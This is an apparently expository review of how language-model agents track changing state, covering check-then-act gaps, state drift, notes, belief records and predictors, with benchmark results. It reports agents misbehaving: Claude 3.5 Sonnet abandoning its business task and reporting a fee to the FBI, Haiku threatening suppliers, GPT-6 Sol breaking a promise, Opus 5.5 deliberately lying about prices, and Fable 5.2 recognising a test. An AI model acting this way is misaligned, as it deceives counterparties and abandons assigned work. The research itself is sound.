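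Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. In 56 of them, the correct sequence of calls read something and later relied on its staying the same, so a fault was possible, though the study's count doesn't show how often one occurred. The average gap between two such calls in the messaging environment was 1.70 seconds. If a fact changes once every 100 minutes, the chance that it changes during that gap is about 1 in 3,500, a risk an agent could often ignore. This calculation assumes that changes come at random, but an attacker can wait for the check and then swap the file. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes later work that found the same weakness in ten open-source browser agents, since a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

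Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences, with GPT-4o as the main model. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. A monitor for risky pairs of calls caught 14% of them in the agent's own plans. The most effective defence merged the two calls into one tool, which cut the gap between them to 0.07 seconds because the model no longer had to read the first result before the second call ran. With all three defences in place, the share of runs containing a vulnerable sequence fell from 12% to 8%.

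A merged tool shortens the gap but does not close it unless the service treats both steps as one. Older computer systems have three ways to do better:

- With a lock, the agent reserves the record and nobody else can change it until the agent has finished. This suits fast programs better than a model that may think for a minute while everyone else waits.
- With a version check, each read returns a version number and the agent sends it back with the change. The service refuses the change if the number is out of date, and the agent reads the record again. An editing tool can do the same with a file's fingerprint.
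- With an atomic operation, the service performs the check and the action as one indivisible step, such as "book this seat if it still costs less than $300".

Version checks suit language-model agents because they let the model take its time and add little overhead when nothing has changed. An atomic operation gives a stronger guarantee, but it is in effect a very short plan-then-execute program. Its condition has to be stated beforehand, so the model cannot look at the result of the check and reconsider before the operation acts. The service has to support all three methods, and an agent clicking through an ordinary website often has none of them. It can only keep the time between looking and acting short, then read the confirmation page to see what it bought.

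## What an agent cannot recover by looking again

A confirmation page shows an agent what it has bought, but not why it wanted the item or whether it had promised someone that it would wait. Kirsh (1991), a cognitive scientist, raised this sort of objection to Brooks's robots in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, which appeared in the same journal volume as Brooks's essay on intelligence without representation. Kirsh took Brooks to be claiming that about 97% of human activity needs no concepts, and asked which activities a creature could manage just by responding to the scene in front of it.

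A jigsaw player can choose each move by looking at the puzzle as it stands. The shape of the gap determines whether a piece fits, a player who is unsure can try it, and a correct piece never spoils a later move. Making tea for guests is harder because the tea-maker has to know how many people there are before putting out the cups, and has to load the tray so that nothing falls or spills on the walk to the parlour.

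Kirsh listed five kinds of activity that depend on more than the present scene:

- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one often has to predict
- responding to things one cannot currently sense, such as future dangers
- following a recipe or advice that someone wrote from another point of view
- solving problems, such as how much paper a parcel needs
- creative activity, including much of conversation

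A language model's training gives it the general knowledge to follow a recipe or hold a conversation, but not the facts of a particular case, such as what a certain supplier will do next week or what the agent told a customer yesterday.

Kirsh also noticed that Brooks's approach assumes that a wrong move rarely does lasting harm. A robot that takes a wrong turn can go back, but only if it can remember the way or recognise where it has been. People often leave markers as they go so that they can later see a fact about the past. Kirsh argued from examples and intuitions, not experiments, and his argument concerned a creature with almost no memory. A language-model agent has its transcript, so the argument applies only where the transcript lacks a fact or the agent fails to use a fact recorded there.

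### Which facts leave a trace

Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records from an old database to a new one. The table lists some facts the agent may need that the records do not contain.

| What the agent needs | Example | What it could read |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose of the task | The licence for the old database ends in June | The instructions, if the user gave the reason |
| A promise | The agent told the sales team that it would leave their records alone until Friday | The email it sent |
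| The reason for an earlier choice | It kept two date formats because an old billing program needs both | The two formats, and the reason if someone wrote it down |
| An option it has ruled out | A faster import method garbled accented names | Usually nothing, because the agent deleted the failed import |
| A past or hidden state | How many records there were before the move, or whether a colleague is about to change them | Backups and logs for the past, nothing for the colleague's intentions |
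| A future consequence | Deleting the old records will break a report that runs once a quarter | Nothing yet, though a trial on a copy might reveal it |

Past states are often the easiest to recover, because software can keep a very complete history. A version-control system, which stores successive versions of a project's files, lets an agent read exactly what a file contained last month. But it won't show which alternatives the programmer considered or why they rejected them.

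A trace is also of little use to an agent that has no reason to look for it. On Thursday, nothing in the sales team's records points to an email, so the agent will search for the details only if it remembers that it made some promise.

Losing track of the options it has ruled out may harm an agent's work the most. When the agent cleans up after the failed import, it removes the evidence that the method doesn't work. If it then looks at the database again, it will find the same slow import and the same tempting shortcut.

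Knowing the purpose of a task matters most when something happens that the instructions didn't anticipate. If records have to be moved because a licence ends in June, moving the most important ones in May is better than moving everything in July. An agent that knows only that it should move the records can't work this out by inspecting them, however carefully it does so.

### State drift

The transcript contains many of these facts, since the agent read them or decided them during the task. But a harness that kept the whole transcript would not by itself solve the problem, because the transcript lists statements in the order they were made, and someone still has to work out from them how things stand now.

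Suppose a user asks an agent to book a dinner for 16 people at tables of four, and the agent books four tables. Later the user mentions that four more people are coming. The dinner now needs five tables, but that number appears nowhere in the transcript. The agent has to notice that the new fact changes an old conclusion. Checking the booking page won't help, because it will correctly show the four tables the agent booked.

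Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, use the term "state drift" for failures in which the model receives the current facts in its text, but the agent acts on an outdated or incomplete version of them. A stale belief, by contrast, arises when the environment changes without the agent seeing it, and looking again may correct it.

To measure drift, Fan and colleagues had to separate it from other causes of wrong answers. They had a language model judge each failure by a fixed series of questions, which checked whether the necessary fact was missing from the text (a retrieval failure), whether the answer failed to address the question, whether it was right but in the wrong format, and whether the agent used the current value but reasoned badly from it. A failure counted as drift only if none of these explained it and the answer matched an outdated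 version of the fact or one that applied to something else. In a second pass, they looked for another explanation for each candidate and reclassified between 32% and 47% of them.

The cleanest result comes from a version of LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories, that gives the model all the evidence it needs, so no failure can be a failure to find information. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 36 of 306 questions wrong, and judges from two model families agreed that 16 of those errors (44.4%) were drift. Drift was the largest category of failure, although it made only about 5% of all answers wrong. It accounted for a larger share of the failures on questions that combined facts from several conversations (10 of 14) than on questions where a single fact had been updated (2 of 8).

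Fan and colleagues also examined MemoryArena, in which an agent carries out linked tasks over several sessions. The judge attributed 63.5% of the failures in shopping to drift, compared with 38.5% in search and 19.0% in travel planning. In travel planning, the agent more often gave an answer that didn't address the question.

These percentages are less certain than they look, because the judges often disagreed. On the LongMemEval failures, two passes by the same model reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.67, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Judges from different model families reached only 0.37. Even the 0.67 looks too high, since the two passes gave the same verdict on 77.8% of cases, and the highest kappa possible at that rate for a yes-or-no decision is about 0.58. When human annotators disagreed with the judge, they found less drift, so Fan and colleagues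 treat their rates as upper limits. The judges hardly agreed at all on what had caused each case of drift.

Fan and colleagues therefore built a test, StateMemBench, in which the cause is known beforehand. It has 234 invented conversations about research, shopping and personal finance. In some, a later statement replaces an earlier one. In others, someone mentions a wrong value more often than the right one, or a number changes and nobody restates the figure that depends on it. For each question, a program works out the current answer and the answer a careless reader would give.

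Given the whole conversation, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.5-9B each answered only 14.9% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5.4-Nano answered 27.7%. DeepSeek gave the answer a careless reader would give 64% of the time. The longest conversations were about 15,000 tokens, which is short for a current model, so lack of context space can't explain the result. The conversations also contained the information needed, since the models did far better when prompted to trace how each value had changed before answering.

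Fan and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by choosing conversations in which simple shortcuts give the wrong answer. The models were also small and answered without reasoning first. Reasoning might have helped, although in a separate trial on 50 LongMemEval questions, DeepSeek scored 84% without it and 76% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Losing the goal and losing its object

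An agent running a shop might forget that it meant to restock the crisps, or it might remember that it meant to restock something but mistakenly order more chocolate. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) calls the first failure commitment drift and the second binding drift, and argues that they need different repairs.

Arjmandi tested this with an agent that plays the interactive games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. A language model proposes goals, hypotheses and actions, and ordinary code decides what to accept and keeps the records. The system has one safeguard against each kind of drift. The code stores a plan that the agent consults so that it doesn't lose its goal. The code also shows every goal next to the object it concerns, at the same place in the prompt on each turn, so that the agent doesn't lose the object. Arjmandi could switch off either safeguard without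 changing the rest of the system.

Measuring drift requires a plan to compare the agent's actions with, even when the agent has none. The code therefore computed the plan the full system would have followed in every run, but hid it from the agent in runs where the plan was switched off. An action counted as a binding error if it was the right kind of action on the wrong object, and as abandonment if both the action and the object differed from the plan.

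With both safeguards on, the agent never abandoned the plan. Without the stored plan, the abandonment rate was 100% in the two of three runs where Arjmandi could measure it. The agent never made a binding error, even without the safeguard against them, and a second game gave the same result.

Both halves of this claim are weaker than they sound. An agent that cannot see a plan is unlikely to follow it, and taking a different action doesn't prove that it has forgotten the goal. Binding errors could hardly occur, because ordinary code determined which object each action hit. Arjmandi acknowledges this and describes the errors as absorbed by the design. The agent also completed no levels in any of 52 runs, so the experiment can't show that keeping to a plan leads to success. The distinction remains useful, because an agent can reread its goal at every step and still apply it to the wrong file.

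### The vending machine business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether agents can keep a simple business going for months. The business is one simulated vending machine with twelve slots. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It searches the web for products, emails wholesalers to order them, sets prices and collects the takings. A second agent does the physical work, such as moving goods from storage into the machine. Sales depend on price, weather, the day of the week and the variety on offer.

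None of this is difficult on any one day, but a run lasts up to 2,000 messages and uses about 25 million tokens. The model receives only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history. To keep anything older available, it can use a notepad or two kinds of database. A run ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs. A person who tried the task for five hours finished with $844. But Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run, and every model had runs that failed.

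These collapses usually started the same way. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed that the goods had arrived, although they might not come until later in the day. It told the second agent to stock the machine and got an error, because the goods weren't in storage. The agent could have waited for the delivery notice or checked the storage again that afternoon, but it decided that something had gone badly wrong.

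In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent also misremembered the rules and thought it would fail after ten days without sales. It looked for a support team that didn't exist, then announced that the business had closed. When the $2 fee continued, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cyber financial crime. The harness kept prompting it to continue its mission, and it replied that the business was dead. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage only once, before a delivery arrived, and then sent the supplier daily legal threats, the last of which set a one-second deadline.

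Looking again would have corrected the original mistake. The later trouble was harder to correct that way, because by then the transcript contained the agent's own statements that the business had closed, and the agent interpreted new observations on that assumption. The fee was good evidence that the business was still running, but the agent took it as evidence of theft. One agent, running Gemini 2.0 Flash, recovered after giving up. It noticed that a delivery email was dated after its attempt to stock the machine, worked out what had happened and started selling again.

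Backlund and Petersson concluded that memory limits did not explain the collapses. They compared the day each model's 30,000-token memory filled up with the day its sales stopped, and found a correlation of only 0.167 across nine models. Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its memory filled, on average, while Haiku's stopped 24 days before.

This is weak evidence, because leaving out a single model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, raises the correlation to about 0.81. Even the higher correlation wouldn't show that full memory caused the collapses, since an agent that uses few tokens per day would both fill its memory and collapse late. Forgetting could still easily cause a collapse 51 days after the memory fills, because the agent keeps losing its oldest messages as new ones arrive. The comparison counts against the idea that models fail because their input keeps growing, but it has little bearing on whether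 they fail because they forget.

In a separate experiment, Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini a memory of 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with the larger ones. If forgetting had been the main problem, more memory should have helped. However, they tested only one small model, with five runs at each size. Sonnet wrote a long summary every day but never read one back, so keeping notes was not enough either.

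### What current models still lose

All of these models are now old, and one reply to the whole argument is that stronger models with longer contexts will stop making such mistakes. On the vending machine task, they largely have. *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs' successor to the 2025 test, lasts a full simulated year and is harsher. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent or go out of business, deliveries run late, and customers demand refunds. The top models keep using their tools at a steady rate for the whole year, across 3,000 to 6,000 messages, with no sign of getting worse.

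Andon Labs gives these average bank balances for some of the models it tested in 2026. Each agent again started with $500.

| Model | Developer | Balance after one year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |

The balances aren't comparable with the 2025 results because the rules and scoring have changed. The new version also provides better tools for notes and reminders, so the results may not be due to the models alone. But an agent that misread one delivery and shut down its business could not have earned this much.

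Models still have smaller lapses. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that models misremember prices "all the time" and that GPT-6 Sol sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Checking the stock list would not have revealed the promise, because the list would have looked the same without it. However, the agent may have remembered the promise and ignored it.

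Misremembering is hard to tell apart from lying. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie if the true figure was in the model's context window, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and, thirteen steps later, told a rival supplier that it paid $1.00, a discounted price it had asked for and been refused. This is a lie by the first criterion, but state drift can also lead a model to quote the wrong figure when the right one is in its context. The error helped Opus in the negotiation, which makes a lie more likely. In another run, Opus was clearly lying, because its reasoning shows it calculating false prices from the real ones.

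*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) made the business larger, with 20 machines, one shared warehouse and 1,372 products to choose from. Five recent models each ran it three times for 180 simulated days. All 15 runs ended with more than the starting 40,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,000, but the other four each averaged between 92,000 and 148,000, well below the 211,000 of an ordinary program that followed fixed rules for pricing and restocking.

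One run shows how much models have improved since 2025. Kimi K3 saw that the warehouse held 4,701 items and sent 49 restocking instructions without checking the count for each product, which it could have looked up. The simulator rejected all of them because there was too little stock of the products requested. The agent then ended the day and waited for its delivery, as the earlier agents should have done.

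GLM-5.3-Flash repeated a mistake it had already corrected. On day 163, it tried to send four machines four units each of a product when only three units were left. The simulator rejected this, and the agent sent the three units to one machine. On day 168, it issued the same four impossible instructions and made the same correction. The agent could read the stock count on both days, but it could not learn from the count that it had made this mistake before and should check first. Shi and colleagues offer these cases as illustrations and do not know how common they are. In 13 of the 15 runs, the business grew more slowly late in the period than early on, though changes in demand and stock may explain this.

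Tests outside simulations are harder to interpret. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI. None of them met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of general capability. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Andon Labs had three leading models run 15 real businesses for 77 hours, starting on 30 November 2026, and that every business lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89, and sold nothing. These losses are poor evidence about memory, because an agent could keep perfect track of its goals and stock and still fail to find customers in three days.

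The reply is therefore right about the worst collapses, at least for the leading models. It is less convincing about state drift, which occurred in conversations far shorter than current context windows. However, nobody has published StateMemBench results for the strongest models. The reply does not apply to facts that are in neither the transcript nor the environment.

Claude Fable 5.2 faced a problem of this last kind on Vending-Bench 2 and came twelfth, despite its high general ability. A Chinese news item, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), relays Andon Labs' account. The model recognised the test and recalled details of the 2025 paper, including how the simulator calculates sales. When a supplier went out of business, it suspected a set-up. It also wondered whether the companies it dealt with were real. It placed only small orders, so it didn't get wholesale prices. Its suspicions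 were partly correct, since the simulator does include dishonest and failing suppliers. But it could not identify them by rereading its inbox, because an honest supplier and a dishonest one can send the same first email.

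## Adding explicit records and predictions of state

An agent can't tell from a supplier's first email whether the supplier is honest, but it can record how each supplier behaves and check that record before the next order. Designers have tried everything from a plain text file to a trained model that predicts what will happen next. Each approach restores some of the internal model that Brooks wanted robots to do without, along with the risk that the model is wrong.

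### Notes, task lists and compaction

The simplest record is a file the agent writes for itself. For example, the agent moving customer records to a new database might keep a file called progress.md that lists the tables it has moved, its promise to the sales team, and the import method that garbled accented names. A task list is a stricter version in which every item has a status such as "pending" or "done".

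Notes kept in a file suit the observe-act loop because the file is both the agent's memory and part of its environment. The file outlasts the transcript, a colleague can correct it, and the agent reads it with the same command as any other file. Notes help only if the agent reads them, and in the vending machine test Claude 3.5 Sonnet never read its daily summaries.

A mistaken note can last a long time. Suppose the import of the billing table stops halfway, but the agent misreads the output and writes "billing: done" in its notes file. The next session starts from that file, so the agent moves on to the reports that depend on billing and marks those as done too. When it later tidies the file, it keeps the billing line. Rereading the file can't reveal the mistake. The agent would have to check the billing table itself, which the note makes seem unnecessary.

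An experiment in *ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) suggests how strongly a written statement can steer a model. In an ALFWorld game, the agent had to heat an apple and put it in a bin. The researchers stopped the game just after the agent had opened the microwave, inserted different thoughts into the transcript and measured the probability of each next action. With no thought, Llama-3.1-8B already favoured heating the apple. A relevant thought made that action more likely, while false or conflicting thoughts made wrong actions more likely. Over 134 games, writing thoughts cut the average entropy of the model's choices, a measure of how spread out its probabilities were, from 1.23 to 0.30. Kim and colleagues concluded that the model relied mainly on the latest thought and much less on the history before it. They tested thoughts rather than notes, but notes also reach the model as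 text.

It therefore helps to write down the evidence as well as the conclusion. Unlike "billing: done", a line such as "billing: 81,204 rows in both databases at 14:05" gives a later session something to check.

Compaction replaces the older part of a transcript with a summary, usually when the transcript approaches a length limit. The model writing the summary has to choose what to keep before it is clear what later steps will need. Losses can accumulate, because each new summary is partly a summary of the last one. If each compaction had a 90% chance of preserving a particular fact, the fact would have about a 59% chance of surviving five compactions. A mistake in a summary is also hard to notice, because the output that would contradict it is no longer in the transcript.

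Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, compared several ways of managing the transcript, using three recent models and four benchmarks:

- ALFWorld, the household text game
- LOCA-Bench, where agents carry out tasks in environments whose descriptions can be very long
- RCA-100, where agents look for the cause of a failure in a large online service
- ClinDiag, where agents make medical diagnoses

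ACON compresses the history whenever it passes a set length. It beat the full transcript in nine of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, tied in one and lost in two. All but one of the gains were under four percentage points, and in one of the losses, Kimi-K3's accuracy on ClinDiag fell from 49.2% to 38.6%. PACE keeps each past step in more or less detail according to how relevant it seems to the next action, so it may lose facts that matter only later. On LOCA-Bench it scored 25 to 28 points below the full transcript with every model.

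### Writing out the state at every step

The agent can restate the situation before each action instead of waiting until the transcript is too long. In *StateAct*, Rozanov and Rei (2024) had the model write the goal, its current location, what it was holding and the places it had visited, followed by a thought and an action. The model produced all of this in one call, both updating the record and acting on it.

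With GPT-3.5, the agent won 77% of ALFWorld games, up from 64% for ReAct. Rozanov and Rei removed the lines in turn to find out which ones helped. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in ALFWorld, WebShop (a simulated online shop) and Textcraft (a crafting game based on Minecraft), averaged over five small open models.

| Written before each action | ALFWorld | WebShop | Textcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
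| Nothing | 51 | 19 | 27 |
| Thought (ReAct) | 58 | 26 | 23 |
| State | 51 | 31 | 22 |
| State and thought | 58 | 18 | 34 |
| Goal | 63 | 24 | 26 |
| Goal and thought | 65 | 18 | 30 |
| Goal, state and thought (StateAct) | 66 | 28 | 31 |

Adding the state to ReAct made no difference in ALFWorld, while adding the goal raised the score by seven points. In Textcraft, where the agent has to remember which ingredients it has, adding the state raised the score by eleven points. In WebShop, adding either one alone to the thought lowered the score, but adding both did not. With only 100 to 134 tasks per model, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

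The state lines were also sometimes wrong. Rozanov and Rei wrote a program that worked out the true state from the actions the game had accepted, and the model's version matched that state 88% of the time. A wrong location line can send the agent back to a cupboard it has already searched. The goal line is less likely to be wrong because the agent only has to copy it, and it stays correct until the user asks for something else.

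ReflAct, Kim and colleagues' own method, asks the model to describe its state in relation to the goal. A ReAct thought might only name the next action, but a ReflAct agent writes that it is at cabinet 2, has found a spray bottle and is therefore closer to putting it on the toilet. Using Llama-3.1-8B, they compared this with simpler instructions in ALFWorld:

| What the model wrote | Games won |
|---|---|
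| Thought about the next action (ReAct) | 29.1% |
| State | 28.4% |
| Goal | 20.9% |
| State and goal | 29.9% |
| State, goal and next action | 39.6% |
| State in relation to the goal (ReflAct) | 60.5% |

On the two other games they tried, every one of the simpler versions did worse than ReAct.

In both studies, a statement of the current state was no substitute for a thought. Stating the goal alone beat ReAct in Rozanov and Rei's test but did much worse in this one. The studies used different models and worked examples, and either could explain the difference. GPT-4o-mini had written the reflections in ReflAct's worked example, and Verma and colleagues had already found that ALFWorld scores depend heavily on the examples.

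Relating the current state to the goal plausibly helps an agent notice what it still has to do. The agent that booked dinner for 16 could correctly write "20 guests, four tables booked" and still not notice that it needed a fifth table. The missing table would be much harder to overlook if the agent had to compare the bookings with what the user wants. In one of Kim and colleagues' games, the agent tried to cool a lettuce with the fridge while standing at a countertop, and nothing happened. In its next reflection, the agent recognized that it had to be at the fridge, and it went there.

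### Checking the record before using it

Unlike these two methods, Luo and colleagues' system, Progression of States (PoS), checks what the model writes. Its record, which they call a belief, contains the goal, the relevant objects with their conditions and relations, and a list of gaps. A gap is either something the agent still has to find out or something it still has to bring about, a distinction also used in Etzioni's Rodney. PoS records a source and a level of confidence for each condition and relation.

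At each step:

1. The agent picks one gap and chooses an action using the belief instead of the full transcript.
2. It reads the result and drafts an updated belief.
3. A checker, the Belief Sentinel, looks for contradictions in the draft, such as a microwave that is both open and closed, and for entries that the evidence does not support.
4. The agent compares these objections with the evidence, revises the draft and adopts it.

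A consistent belief does not guarantee progress, so PoS also computes a health score over the last few steps:

H = 1 − max[P × max(S, R)]

P is the share of gaps that have stayed open throughout, S is the share of steps that made no progress, and R measures how often the relevant part of the belief has returned to an earlier condition. The outer maximum is over the two kinds of gap. Suppose the agent has been looking for a lettuce for five steps. The gap has stayed open (P = 1), four of the five steps made no progress (S = 0.8) and half of them returned to an earlier condition (R = 0.5), so H = 0.2.

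If H falls below a threshold, the harness adds an instruction that depends on the pattern. The instruction may forbid an action that keeps having no effect, break a cycle, or direct the agent back to its chosen gap. It also requires new evidence if the gap is a missing fact, or a change in the world if the gap is something to achieve. Such an instruction might have stopped Dutta and Hsiao's agent from repeatedly returning to a fridge with no lettuce in it.

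PoS scored highest in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark. When Luo and colleagues removed the consistency check, its scores on LOCA-Bench with the three models fell to 44.6%, 67.4% and 62.7%, roughly matching their scores with the plain transcript (43.6%, 69.7% and 62.9%). On RCA-100, PoS stayed well ahead even without the check, perhaps because a diagnosing agent mostly gathers evidence and changes little, so its belief has fewer chances to go out of date. One weakness of the check is that the Sentinel runs on the same model as the agent and may make the same mistakes.

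The *State-Centric Decision Process* (SDP) stores a plan, and checks that. Before acting, the model writes a series of statements that should become true one after another, ending with the goal. For a task such as boiling water, seven statements covered what the reference solution did in 36 actions. The agent then repeats a short cycle:

1. It chooses an action meant to make the next statement true.
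2. A validator reads the result and counts how many of the next statements, in order, now hold.
3. If at least one holds, the agent moves forward by that number.
4. If none holds, it tries a different action, and after a set number of failures it rewrites the rest of the plan.

The agent plans first but reads each result before choosing another action, so this is not plan-then-execute. The plan specifies what should be true but leaves open how to achieve it, much like Suchman's map.

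On ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments, SDP scored 59.2 with GPT-4, against 47.9 for the best earlier method and 36.4 for ReAct. On the long tasks it scored 50.4, against 34.8 for the best planner. Its most striking result was on TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips within a budget and other constraints, where it passed 61.7% of tasks and ReAct with the same model passed 7.2%. But software removed the options that broke the constraints before SDP's model chose among them, so this filtering may explain much of the difference. Some of the other comparisons were with methods that ran on different models.

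SDP depends on its validator. Based on recorded runs, it would score only an estimated 15.7 on ScienceWorld if the validator accepted everything. When the real validator certified that the agent had reached the goal, the answer was correct 79% of the time on HotpotQA and 60% on MuSiQue, whose questions link up to four facts. A false statement that passes becomes the starting point for later steps, like the mistaken note about billing. When the validator required complete results, the agent filled the gaps with plausible inventions. It did better when it could pass on partial findings marked as uncertain.

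### Beliefs with probabilities

When the evidence is ambiguous, the agent should record how likely each possibility is. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) gives this job to a separate program instead of the language model. The program stores a probability for every possible state of the world and updates the probabilities after each action. The model receives only these probabilities, not the transcript.

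The update has two steps. Let b(s) be the current probability of state s. First, the program predicts the effect of the action, a:

b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

T is the chance that the action moves the world from state s to state s′. Then it corrects the prediction using the observation, o, with Bayes's rule:

b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) b̄(s′) / Σₓ Z(o | x, a) b̄(x)

Z is the chance of making that observation if the world is now in state s′. The denominator sums over all states x so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

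One of their tests was a standard puzzle in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Listening costs 1 point and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door costs 100. At the start, the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.5. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the first step changes nothing. If the agent hears the tiger on the left, the second step gives

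(0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

If it hears the tiger on the left again, the probability becomes

(0.85 × 0.85) / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) ≈ 0.97

Opening the right-hand door after one sound would lose 6.5 points on average (0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100). Opening it after two matching sounds would gain about 6.7. If the second sound came from the right, the probability would return to 0.5.

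The prediction step matters when the world can change by itself. Suppose the tiger had a 10% chance of switching doors before the agent acted. The probability that it was on the left would drop from 0.97 to about 0.88 (0.97 × 0.9 + 0.03 × 0.1), and opening the right-hand door would again lose points on average, so the agent should listen again. The same reasoning underlies the rule for when to re-observe, except that here the agent's first observation was also unreliable.

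GPT-4o with the engine avoided the tiger in 38 of 40 games (95%). Without a record of beliefs, it won 32 (80%) because it always opened a door after the first sound. A version that kept its beliefs in ordinary prose also opened a door at once and won 32. The engine's advantage is uncertain, since GPT-4o with the engine won only 21 of 25 games (84%) in a separate run with the same settings. On a larger task with 64 states, the three versions' average scores were too close to tell apart. Chattopadhayay and Halder had also planned to test ReAct but ran only three of their six planned comparisons.

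A bigger obstacle is that somebody has to supply T and Z. The rules of the tiger puzzle specify both, but nobody knows the probability that a colleague will rename a setting. Each independent yes-or-no fact also doubles the number of states, the same growth that Ginsberg cited as an objection to universal plans. Approximate methods can reduce the computation, but they still need some model of how the world behaves.

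### Predicting a result before acting

Notes and beliefs mostly describe the current state. A predictor estimates what an action would do, which is most useful when the agent can't undo the action. For example, before making an irreversible payment, an agent can draft 64 payment requests, predict the outcome of each and send only the one with the best prediction.

Guo, Domingues and colleagues (2025), in *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents*, trained a small model from the company Cohere both to write tool calls and to predict their results. It learned to make the predictions from logs of earlier calls. In these experiments, it predicted only whether a call would pass the benchmark's check. The model was right 93.6% of the time, compared with about 71% for always guessing the more common result.

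Learning to predict also improved the calls. After both training stages, a model that had learned to predict results made correct calls for 86.7% of requests, compared with 80.2% for one that had not. After the first stage alone, the largest improvement was on requests that none of the available tools could satisfy. The model handled 76% of these correctly, up from 58%.

Choosing among several drafts added less. Success rose from 84.3% with one randomly sampled draft to 88.4% with 64. But the model's single most likely call already succeeded 86.7% of the time, so the extra computation improved on it by only 1.7 percentage points. The predictions may be more valuable for deciding when to refuse a request. Guo and colleagues let the model refuse if no draft had a predicted chance of success above 92%. With 64 drafts, it refused 13% of requests, and about 5% of the calls it did make were wrong.

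These tests involved one call at a time. Over a longer task, replacing results with predictions would be dangerous. If an agent assumed the outcomes of ten calls in a row, and each prediction were independently right 93.6% of the time, all ten would be right only about 52% of the time. Reading each real result prevents errors from building up this way, but even one wrong prediction can cause harm if it leads the agent to make a payment it can't reverse.

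*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) presents two models that predict the text an environment would return, such as a command's output or the contents of a phone's next screen, rather than only pass or fail. They learned from more than 10 million recorded interactions. Another model compared predictions with what real environments had returned at 2,170 steps taken by agents. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model scored 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five qualities scored.

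The larger model scored 68.5 on software engineering but only 37.8 on web searches, although no other model did better on searches. Much of what happens when a program runs follows from code the model has already read. The facts an agent most needs to look up, such as search results, are the hardest to predict because they depend on pages the model has never seen and that may have changed since its training.

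The measured benefits come mainly from using the predictor as a practice environment. The Qwen Team trained an agent in about 4,000 simulated environments, and its score on Claw-Eval, a benchmark of everyday digital work, rose from 65.4 to 69.7. When a general-purpose model simulated the environments instead, the score rose only to 66.7. In another experiment, an agent that practised with a simulated search engine, which the team had instructed to make searches harder, scored 50.3% on a search benchmark, compared with 45.6% for an agent that practised with a live one. In both experiments, the trained agent read real results during its tasks, so these gains don't show that an agent should trust predictions while working on a task.

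### Whether the gains last

Three of these methods were tested on ALFWorld, so we can see how their results change as the underlying model improves. The last column gives the share of the original failures that each method eliminated.

| Study | Model | Games won without the method | Games won with it | Failures eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1% | 60.5% | 44% |
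| Luo and colleagues | Qwen3.7-Plus | 62.7% | 88.8% | 70% |
| Rozanov and Rei | GPT-3.5 | 63.7% | 77.0% | 37% |
| Kim and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B | 81.3% | 83.6% | 12% |
| Luo and colleagues | Kimi-K3 | 81.3% | 94.0% | 68% |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-4o | 85.1% | 93.3% | 55% |
| Luo and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | 93.3% | 97.0% | 56% |

The gain in percentage points shrinks as models improve, mostly because they have fewer failures left to eliminate. With GLM-5.3, PoS won only two more games out of 134 than the best competing method. ALFWorld is now too easy to show whether PoS still helps models this strong.

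On RCA-100, which leaves more room for improvement, PoS beat the best competing method by 10.7 points with Qwen3.7-Plus, 9.7 with Kimi-K3 and 8.7 with GLM-5.3, so most of its advantage remained when the model changed. On LOCA-Bench, its lead grew to between 11 and 16 points when the environment descriptions reached 256,000 tokens. Explicit beliefs seem to help most when the agent has to infer a hidden cause or work from a very long history. None of these comparisons includes the strongest proprietary models of late 2026.

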